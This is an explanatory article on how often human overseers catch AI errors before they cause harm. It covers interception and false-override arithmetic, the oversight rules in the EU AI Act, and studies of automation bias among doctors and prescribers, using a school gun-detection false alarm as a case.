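# How Often Human Overseers Catch AI Errors Before They Cause Harm

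## What an interception rate is and how to calculate it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person to check an AI system's output or actions and step in when the system is wrong. Doctors do this with diagnostic software, drivers with cars that steer themselves, and programmers with software agents. The interception rate, a measure of how well this oversight works, is the share of the system's errors that the person stops or corrects before they cause harm. The total number of errors is hard to count, so people often quote easier figures instead, such as how often the person rejects the system's output.

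A case from an American school illustrates the difference. On 20 October 2025 a student was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when Omnilert's gun-detection software, which scans footage from the district's security cameras, flagged the bag as a possible weapon. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a member of the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. A district spokesperson acknowledged in Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* that the principal had not known of the cancellation. Four teenagers have since sued. Matthews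 (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports their allegation that officers came with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

If the students' complaint is accurate, three people checked the output, judged it correctly and acted within two minutes, but the students were still handcuffed. This case would count as a success in a tally of correctly cancelled alerts, but it was not an interception because the error still caused harm.

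An AI error here is an output or action that is wrong by a standard independent of the overseer's opinion, such as what the student was actually holding. Errors include omissions as well as false alarms. If the software had failed to flag a real gun, reviewers who see only alerts could not have caught the error.

The overseer is the person an organisation expects to check the system's output or action and stop or correct it when it is wrong. At Kenwood, several people fit that description. According to Matthews, Omnilert's own monitoring staff review alerts before school security personnel receive them. If they did so that evening, they let the bag through as a possible gun and the district's reviewers did not. Two groups checking the same software can therefore have quite different interception rates, so a published rate means little unless the reader knows which group it describes.

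Harm is the injury, loss or violation of rights that an error causes. Many errors cause no harm even when nobody catches them. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone caught it or by luck. An error counts as intercepted only if the overseer stops or corrects it before it causes harm.

### The four steps of an interception

To intercept an error, an overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, judge correctly that it is, have the means to change the outcome, and act in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers in computer science, psychology and law, lists similar preconditions for monitoring a system and intervening in it.

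Noticing depends first on whether any sign of the error reaches the overseer. Systems can hide the relevant cues, deliver them late or scatter them across several screens, and a tired or badly trained overseer may still miss a cue that does arrive. Judging requires the overseer to weigh the cues, and prior beliefs, experience and the perceived downsides of stepping in all affect the decision. Gaube and colleagues say the means to intervene include authority, skill, willingness to act and an available action that would address the risk. The time between the first cue and the failure limits what the overseer can do at every stage.

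The Kenwood reviewers noticed and judged the error quickly and without trouble, but they lacked the means to stop its effects. They could cancel the alert in the software, but the district also sent alerts and cancellations to other administrators "for awareness purposes", and cancelling could not stop a principal who acted on the alert alone. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues call this missing condition "causal power". They name three other conditions of effective oversight: epistemic access (being able to find out what matters about the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. Intentions are easy to overlook, but a reviewer whose employer rewards rapid acceptance of AI output may have all the necessary information and authority and still approve errors.

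Each step depends on the one before, so their success rates multiply. Suppose an overseer notices 90% of errors, judges 90% of those correctly, has the means to stop 90% of the ones that remain, and acts in time in 90% of those cases. The interception rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The rate can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step, so if half of a system's errors cause harm faster than a person can react, training overseers can't raise it above 50%.

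### The arithmetic of helping and spoiling

An overseer can also introduce errors by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones, which are called false overrides. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, a model from the psychology of perception in which an observer accumulates evidence until there is enough to justify acting. An overseer who acts on less evidence will catch more errors but also commit more false overrides. The interception rate can therefore rise even if overseers get no better at distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones.

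Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the interception rate, and *f* the false-override rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that the overseer spoils. The errors left at the end are the ones the overseer missed plus the ones the overseer introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without an overseer, the rate would be *e*. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if *e*·*d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*, that is, if corrections outnumber spoiled outputs.

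In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. The overseer overrides 60 of the 1,000, correcting 20 wrong outputs and making 40 correct ones wrong.

| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output wrong | 20 (corrected) | 30 (missed) | 50 |
| AI output right | 40 (spoiled) | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The overseer catches 20 of the 50 errors, so the interception rate is 40%. The override rate, the share of all outputs that the overseer rejects or changes, is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The overseer also wrongly overrides 40 of the 950 correct outputs, a false-override rate of about 4.2%. Even at that low rate, the 40 new errors and the 30 missed ones add up to 70, compared with 50 if the AI had worked alone.

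The override rate alone is almost no guide to this result. If the 60 overrides had included all 50 errors, the interception rate would have been 100% and the final total would have been 10 errors. If they had included none, the interception rate would have been zero and the total would have been 110. The override rate is 6% in both cases. Somebody who overrode 6% of outputs at random would, on average, correct 3 errors and spoil 57 correct outputs, leaving 104 errors.

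Human oversight helps only if *f* stays below *e*·*d*/(1 − *e*). This limit gets lower as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

| AI error rate | Highest tolerable *f* if the overseer catches 40% of errors | Highest tolerable *f* if the overseer catches every error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

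At an error rate of 1%, an overseer who catches 40% of errors can spoil about 4 of every 990 correct outputs without increasing the total number of errors. If the person in the worked example still spoiled 4.2% of correct outputs, the total would rise from 10 errors per thousand outputs to about 48. Even an overseer who caught every error would have to leave about 99% of correct outputs unchanged to keep the total from rising.

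These calculations count every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others, as with missing a gun and sending police to a boy with a snack. In the worked example, the overseer removes 20 errors and adds 40, so oversight reduces total harm if an AI error does more than twice the damage of a spoiled output. At an error rate of 1%, with the same *d* and *f*, an AI error would have to do more than ten times the damage. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating a fair number of false overrides where a missed error can kill someone, but it requires an estimate of both kinds of harm.

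The formula also requires every override to change a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one. This is true of yes-or-no judgements, but a person editing a drafted letter or a treatment plan may replace one mistake with another, or reword a sentence that was fine without making it wrong. Both kinds of edit raise the override rate, but neither is an interception or a false override.

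### Two standards of success

An overseer who never overrides anything has an interception rate of zero and a false-override rate of zero, and leaves the error rate unchanged. This is the extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, instead of checking for oneself. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, quote an older description of it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". Such deference lowers both *d* and *f*. It may produce the fewest errors when the system is very accurate, but it removes the only protection when the system is failing, so whether it counts as a failure of oversight depends on what it is compared with.

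Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight can count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person would have done unaided. A pair can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the unaided person gets 10% of cases wrong. In the worked example, the pair gets 7% wrong and the AI alone gets 5% wrong, so the pair does better than the unaided person but worse than the AI. If the AI deteriorates until 40% of its outputs are wrong, and the person catches half of those errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs, the pair gets 23% wrong. The pair then does better than the AI but worse than the unaided person. Schlicker and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in one experiment, where physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that the researchers made steadily less reliable.

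Comparing the human-AI pair with the AI alone helps decide whether to keep the overseer, and comparing it with the unaided person helps decide whether to keep the AI. A high interception rate doesn't guarantee that the pair will outperform either one. At an AI error rate of 5%, someone who catches 90% of errors but spoils 5% of correct outputs leaves 52 or 53 errors per thousand, slightly more than the 50 the AI would have left alone. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection comes next. The most demanding is synergy, which can extend to the pair outperforming both the AI and the person working separately.

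The usable standard depends partly on the level of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does itself, from offering information to acting unless stopped. When software only suggests a diagnosis, an error has no effect until somebody accepts it, and the same doctor can plausibly make the diagnosis without help. When a machine acts unless stopped, an error takes effect if nobody intervenes, and whether somebody does often depends on the time available. Some automated systems handle so many cases that no workforce could do the task by hand, so there may be no unaided person to compare with.

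### What the law and recent frameworks ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives as amended up to July 2026, mainly requires that overseers be equipped to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements match the first three steps of an interception fairly closely. Oversight must be possible while the system is in use, but the article includes nothing about how much time a person needs.

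For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features), at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate. Adding a second checker blocks more wrong matches, but also more right ones. If each checker independently rejects 40% of wrong matches and 4% of right ones, together they block 64% of the wrong matches and about 8% of the right ones. In practice, the checkers are probably not fully independent, because both see the same machine's suggestion.

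Article 14 does not set a minimum interception rate. It requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" but does not specify how to establish that they do. Similar but less specific rules on human involvement are already in force in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

The article does not bind anyone yet, either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, delayed the article's application to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant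 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one standard for high-risk systems as finished, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

Researchers have also tried to define "effective" in practical terms. Langer and colleagues report that the evaluation group at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed measuring the overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental load; the organisation's documentation and costs; the time an intervention takes to resolve a problem; and the AI system's performance with and without oversight. Most of these describe the conditions for catching errors, but the last measures results and corresponds to the better-than-the-AI standard.

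Gaube and colleagues go further and define effectiveness by outcome, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. They also separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers follow the system over weeks and retrain or redesign it, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Real-time overseers determine *d* and *f*, while systemic oversight works mostly by reducing *e*. As *e* falls, so does the tolerable *f*, which makes real-time oversight harder to justify. Their template for documenting who oversees what has been tried in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring trial, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This finding about the design is useful before deployment,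 but it does not measure how many errors the two would catch.

### Why the denominator is hard to know

The interception rate is hard to measure because missed errors leave no record. An organisation's logs usually contain the overrides, however, and a careful review can sort those into corrections and spoiled outputs. Subtracting the spoiled outputs from the corrections shows whether the overseer is reducing the number of errors. To reduce it, more than half of the consequential overrides must be right. In the worked example only a third are, which an auditor could discover without reviewing any accepted cases.

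Calculating the interception rate also requires the number of missed errors, which are among the outputs accepted as correct. With 20 known corrections, 5 missed errors would mean an interception rate of 80%, and 180 would mean 10%, but the log would look the same in both cases. Checking a sample of accepted outputs gives only a rough estimate. In the worked example, an audit of 100 of the 940 accepted outputs would find about 3 errors. At 95% confidence, 3 in 100 is consistent with 6 to 80 missed errors among all 940, and so with an interception rate between 20% and 77%. The auditors also have to be right where the overseer was wrong, which is harder if they look at the same screen and share the same habits.

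Four main sources of evidence address the problem. In experiments with known errors, researchers choose which outputs are wrong, so they know the exact denominator, but the setting is artificial. Counterfactual simulation replays events on a computer to estimate what would have happened if the person had not stepped in, and its accuracy depends on how well it models the road or the ward. Later discovery relies on events such as a follow-up test or a complaint to expose errors that the overseer accepted, so it is more likely to find errors with visible consequences. Incident reports reconstruct single failures in detail but rarely count the errors that people caught. Organisations can also plant known errors in live work, or estimate the number of missed errors by comparing two reviewers.

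The Kenwood case belongs with the incident reports. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident and sent the findings to the district's superintendent. Such an inquiry can establish why a cancelled alert still brought police to the school. Calculating an interception rate would also require knowing how many other false alerts the software raised, how many of those the reviewers stopped, and how many real weapons the software never flagged.

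## Doctors given wrong diagnostic advice by AI

Medical experiments measure interception more directly than most other evidence. Researchers give doctors cases with known diagnoses, along with AI advice that they have made wrong for some of the cases. The doctors' accuracy on the wrong-advice cases is the interception rate, and how often they reject correct advice is the false-override rate.

The result is hard to interpret without knowing how the doctors would have done alone. Suppose they get 50% of the cases right with wrong advice, and so fail to correct half of the AI's errors. The advice has lowered their accuracy by 30 points if they would have got 80% right unaided, but has made no difference if they would have got 50% right anyway. When a case has more than two possible answers, a doctor can also reject the AI's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one. *The Influence of Large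 Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images, counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That is a sensible way to measure deference, but for the interception rate, any wrong final answer is a miss.

### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues' experiment on heart sounds had 48 participants. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and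 none of the last ten.

Accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so 58.3% is also the interception rate. The group as a whole did only a little better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, with a 95% range of roughly 51% to 66% based on the published spread of scores.

The participants also did worse than the AI when it was working well. In the first block, the AI made one error in ten answers and the participants made nearly two. They must have answered wrongly in between about 10% of the cases the AI got right, if they all missed its one error, and about 21%, if they all caught it. The higher figure is nearly twice the 11% at which oversight stops reducing errors.

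Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. This second procedure, called cognitive forcing, is meant to keep the AI's answer from anchoring people's judgement. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but in the last block the group with cognitive forcing caught 52.1% of the errors, while the group without it caught 64.6%. With 24 people in each group, the 95% range for that gap runs from about 2 points in favour of forcing to 27 points against it. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that forcing helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

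The first answers of the group with cognitive forcing also show how accurate participants were without the AI. These answers did not get significantly worse from block to block, but final accuracy was below this unaided level in each of the last three blocks. On balance, participants gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively link this to participants' confidence, which dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Participants had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong.

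Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without a prompt that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI had just given ten wrong answers in a row.

Participants saw a visual trace of each heart sound while they listened. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a trace from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had failed. The mismatch may have confused people as well as warned them, and it began exactly when the system's reliability dropped to zero, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The mismatch alone is unlikely to explain the result, because participants' first answers stayed stable on the same mismatched material, but 24 people are too few to rule out a modest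 effect. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed.

### Feedback after every patient

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians recruited online decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. After each decision they saw whether the patient recovered, feedback that participants in the heart-sound study did not get. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

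The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, a 17-point gap caused entirely by a meaningless label. The average physician treated about 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and would have seen about 12 of them recover, the same proportion as among treated patients in the other group. Yet the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest, when the correct answer for both was 50.

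In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. Part of this mistake has little to do with AI, since people tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, but the difference between the two groups came from the labels.

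These averages don't give an interception rate, because they don't separate physicians who recognised that the labels were misleading from those who didn't. The physicians also lacked the patient histories they would have in practice, and Vinas and colleagues didn't tell them how well the AI had been tested. Doctors might be more sceptical of a system described as experimental. Still, the physicians in the first experiment averaged 13 years of professional experience, and the evidence they needed was on the screen. Their general attitudes to AI did not significantly affect how they treated the patients.

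### Does medical experience help?

Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment either, though with only 11 experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Radiology studies show a clearer effect of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing and categorising findings in breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the size of each group.

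| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong (interception rate) | Wrong ratings across all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column follows from the two before it, given 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Accepting every suggestion would have produced 30% wrong ratings, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than the supposed AI, by about one percentage point. They caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced readers but still missed over half. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions these radiologists would have rated correctly alone. A wrong BI-RADS category helps decide what happens to the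 patient next, but it is not yet a wrong diagnosis.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. In 63% of their readings of those spots without the AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm. With the AI, this share fell to 23%, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The share fell from 60% to 47% for board-certified radiologists, which was not a significant change, and stayed at 63% for specialists in brain imaging.

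This is weak evidence, with only three readers in each group, but the pattern is similar to the one in mammography. The AI also raised the share of real aneurysms that the inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%. Deferring to it was therefore reasonable for them in some ways, though it led to false alarms. Kim and colleagues also heard from two radiologists who would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, so an error they had recognized would still take effect.

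Errors of omission can be harder to catch than false alarms, because nothing on the image is marked for a second look. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten working breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI, so professional experience was evidently not enough to protect them. The experiment was small, and the researchers had deliberately enriched the image set with errors.

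The most favourable result for doctors comes from dermatology. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions and asked for up to three diagnoses. Wrong AI suggestions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whereas 320 medical students doing the same task deferred more to the AI. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, where Xu works, calls expertise a "firewall".

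Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. If they did about as well on the cases where the AI was wrong, they corrected roughly one error in nine. In the other cases, they may have rejected the AI's diagnosis but did not replace it with the right one.

The low baseline also affects the measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Each physician saw only two or three such cases. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two cases wrong 78% of the time, and so be classed as deferential. Less accurate physicians are more likely to meet this definition, which partly explains the finding that deferential physicians were less accurate to begin with. The comparison with students is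 still useful because both groups did the same task, but it is better evidence of relative reliance on the AI than of how many errors anyone stopped.

Experience may also make doctors less willing to accept correct AI advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) compared five cardiologists' performance with and without an AI that correctly identified all 100 patients with a severely narrowed heart valve. The cardiologists found 79.4% of these cases without the AI and 83.8% with it, so they rejected its correct advice on about one severe case in six. The less experienced cardiologists appeared more willing to accept the AI's help, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had developed the system themselves. The AI also flagged 18 of 50 moderate cases as probably severe,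 so following it blindly would have caused false positives.

Sánchez describes a similar failure to benefit from good advice in a trial of 50 physicians working through complex written cases. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. To catch more errors without rejecting more good advice, doctors have to be able to tell good advice from bad, and the very experienced readers in the mammography and aneurysm studies seem to have had some of that skill. Long experience in medicine does little to make up for a lack of skill at the particular judgement, which may be why long-serving doctors did so badly with an invented disease.

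### Attempts to improve the rate

The heart-sound result doesn't settle whether cognitive forcing works. Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Among physicians who received a written explanation from a language model, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first, but final accuracy across all cases was about the same in both orders. Because the measure of deference has the weakness described above, the case for asking doctors to answer first rests more on a plausible mechanism than on errors caught. Answering first shows doctors when they disagree with the AI, but they still have to work out who is right, and those who doubt their own judgement may defer anyway.

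Explanations are meant to help with that second problem by letting the doctor check the AI's reasoning. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. For people with little medical knowledge, explanations can make wrong predictions more misleading. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, 623 members of the public judged whether skin marks were melanoma. A wrong prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and one with a fluent explanation from a language model lowered it by 21.1.

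Training doctors in the weaknesses of AI does not reliably protect them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

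Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages understate the effect of the errors because only three of the six cases contained them. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians given flawed advice had the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. After the trial's statistical adjustments, the estimate is closer to 54%. Both estimates include physicians who never looked at the chatbot's answer, so those who read the wrong advice probably caught fewer errors than these figures suggest.

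All the participants had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. But the effect was still large after 20 hours of instruction. Warnings specifically about AI may also miss part of the problem, because in an experiment Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

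A newer trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is testing a behavioural nudge, a change in how information appears that steers people without restricting their choices. It started in January 2026 with a planned 50 participants, and the trial registry lists it as still recruiting. Physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 receive a reminder of its baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The general reminder may make doctors more or less cautious about everything, which would change interceptions and false overrides together, and the 96% figure in the heart-sound experiment may well have encouraged misplaced trust. The signal for each case could raise the interception rate without leading doctors to reject correct advice, but only if the AI's confidence is lower when it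 is wrong.

### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

The main objection to these experiments is that the AI is wrong far too often. Sánchez points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use, and in the heart-sound experiment half of the AI's answers were wrong. This is a strong objection to overall accuracy scores. The 73.3% in the Pakistani trial would almost certainly have been higher with one planted error instead of three. But the interception rate is calculated only from cases where the advice was wrong, so adding more errors does not lower it unless they change how doctors behave.

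Frequent errors in an experiment probably make doctors look better at catching them than they are in practice. Repeated bad advice gives people reason to become suspicious, and trust fell slightly during the heart-sound experiment. A doctor whose system fails once in several hundred cases gets no such warning, and rare errors are generally harder to spot. Real errors may also cluster in difficult cases, where the doctor most needs help, whereas Schlicker and colleagues chose recordings of similar difficulty for every block.

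Doctors in a clinic could catch a larger share of AI errors than participants in the experiments did when the errors conflict with other evidence about the patient. They can examine the patient, read the notes, order another test or ask a colleague, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone. Participants had little or none of this. But errors are rarer in practice than in the experiments, which is a reason to expect doctors to catch a smaller share of them.

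High error rates also occur outside experiments in which researchers plant errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a system for reading X-rays that had performed well on its original test data but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. Its feedback generally helped the radiographers and students who used it, but not when it was wrong. Even an accurate system's alerts can be mostly wrong if the disease is rare. Suppose 2% of patients have an aneurysm, and an AI correctly classifies 95% of those who do and 95% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 19 real aneurysms and 49 false ones, so 72% of its flags would be wrong.

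Results from routine care are more encouraging, but they are little help in measuring how often doctors intercept AI errors. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. On these measures, radiologists with AI did at least as well as radiologists alone. To calculate an interception rate, researchers would also have to count the cancers that the AI rated as low risk and how many of those the radiologists found anyway.

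Doctors' ability to catch errors may change as they use AI. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The comparison covered only a few months and had no control group, so other changes could explain the drop. If using AI did weaken their skills, experiments on doctors who are new to AI will overestimate how well doctors perform after years of relying on it.

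The clearest field example of an unnoticed failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Hospitals had been using it routinely without recognising this. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to work out how often it was wrong.

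## Computer alerts when drugs are prescribed

For more than 20 years, software has checked doctors' prescriptions and warned of possible dangers. Hospital logs now contain millions of doctors' responses to these warnings. According to *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of current systems follow fixed rules that experts wrote in advance, rather than using a learned model. The overseer's task is still much the same as with diagnostic AI, because somebody has to decide whether the machine is right before the patient takes the drug.

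### How the software checks an order

When a doctor enters a drug and a dose, the software looks up the drug in a medication knowledge base, a database of drug facts and rules that most hospitals buy from an outside company. It compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies, age, diagnoses and test results. If the order meets the conditions of a rule, an alert appears. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a rule that triggers an alert for the diabetes drug metformin when creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 50 millilitres per minute.

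A prescribing alert system can make two kinds of error. It can give a false alert, which warns against an order that is right for the patient, as when kidney function dips briefly below the threshold for metformin and recovers. It can also fail to warn about a dangerous order, which is a missing alert. The prescriber catches a false alert by overriding it, but can catch a missing alert only by noticing the danger without help. Overriding a true alert is called a false override.

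Alerts are often missing because of a hospital's own settings. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, studied results from a test in which hospitals enter unsafe orders for fictitious patients and record whether their software flags them. With every alert switched on, one commercial knowledge base flagged 94% of the unsafe orders. Hospitals using the same product in 2018 flagged 65.7% on average, with a range of 24% to 100%. They flagged 96.6% of the orders that conflicted with an allergy, but only 36.1% of those unsuited to the patient's diagnosis and 22% of those unsuited to the patient's age. Recent results across all hospitals average about 75%. The test does not penalise false alerts, so switching on every alert raises the score even if doctors would then get too many warnings to read.

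### Prescribing with wrong alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether prescribers rely too heavily on alert software. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine fictitious patients. Each case included one drug that the patient should not have received under any circumstances. In three cases the software correctly flagged that drug. In another three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead. In the last three it gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking. The students could always consult a drug reference, and the researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

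| Software support | Dangerous orders missed | Safe drug wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students caught 22.2% of the dangerous orders that the software failed to flag, compared with 50.9% when they knew no software was checking the orders. This drop is good evidence of automation bias, because the lack of an alert suggested that an order was safe. The students also overrode only 35.7% of the false alerts.

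Neither task complexity nor interruptions made a significant difference to these errors. Simple cases had three drugs to prescribe and complex ones had eight, with more of the patient's history to consider. With incorrect support, students missed 79.2% of dangerous orders in simple cases, 79.3% in simple cases with an interruption and 75% in complex ones. This is weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter, because the complex cases were hardly more difficult even without software, when students missed 48.3% of dangerous orders in complex cases and 45.8% in simple ones. The interruption was a dose calculation, and students' half-finished orders were still on the screen afterwards, so it was easier to recover from than interruptions on a busy ward.

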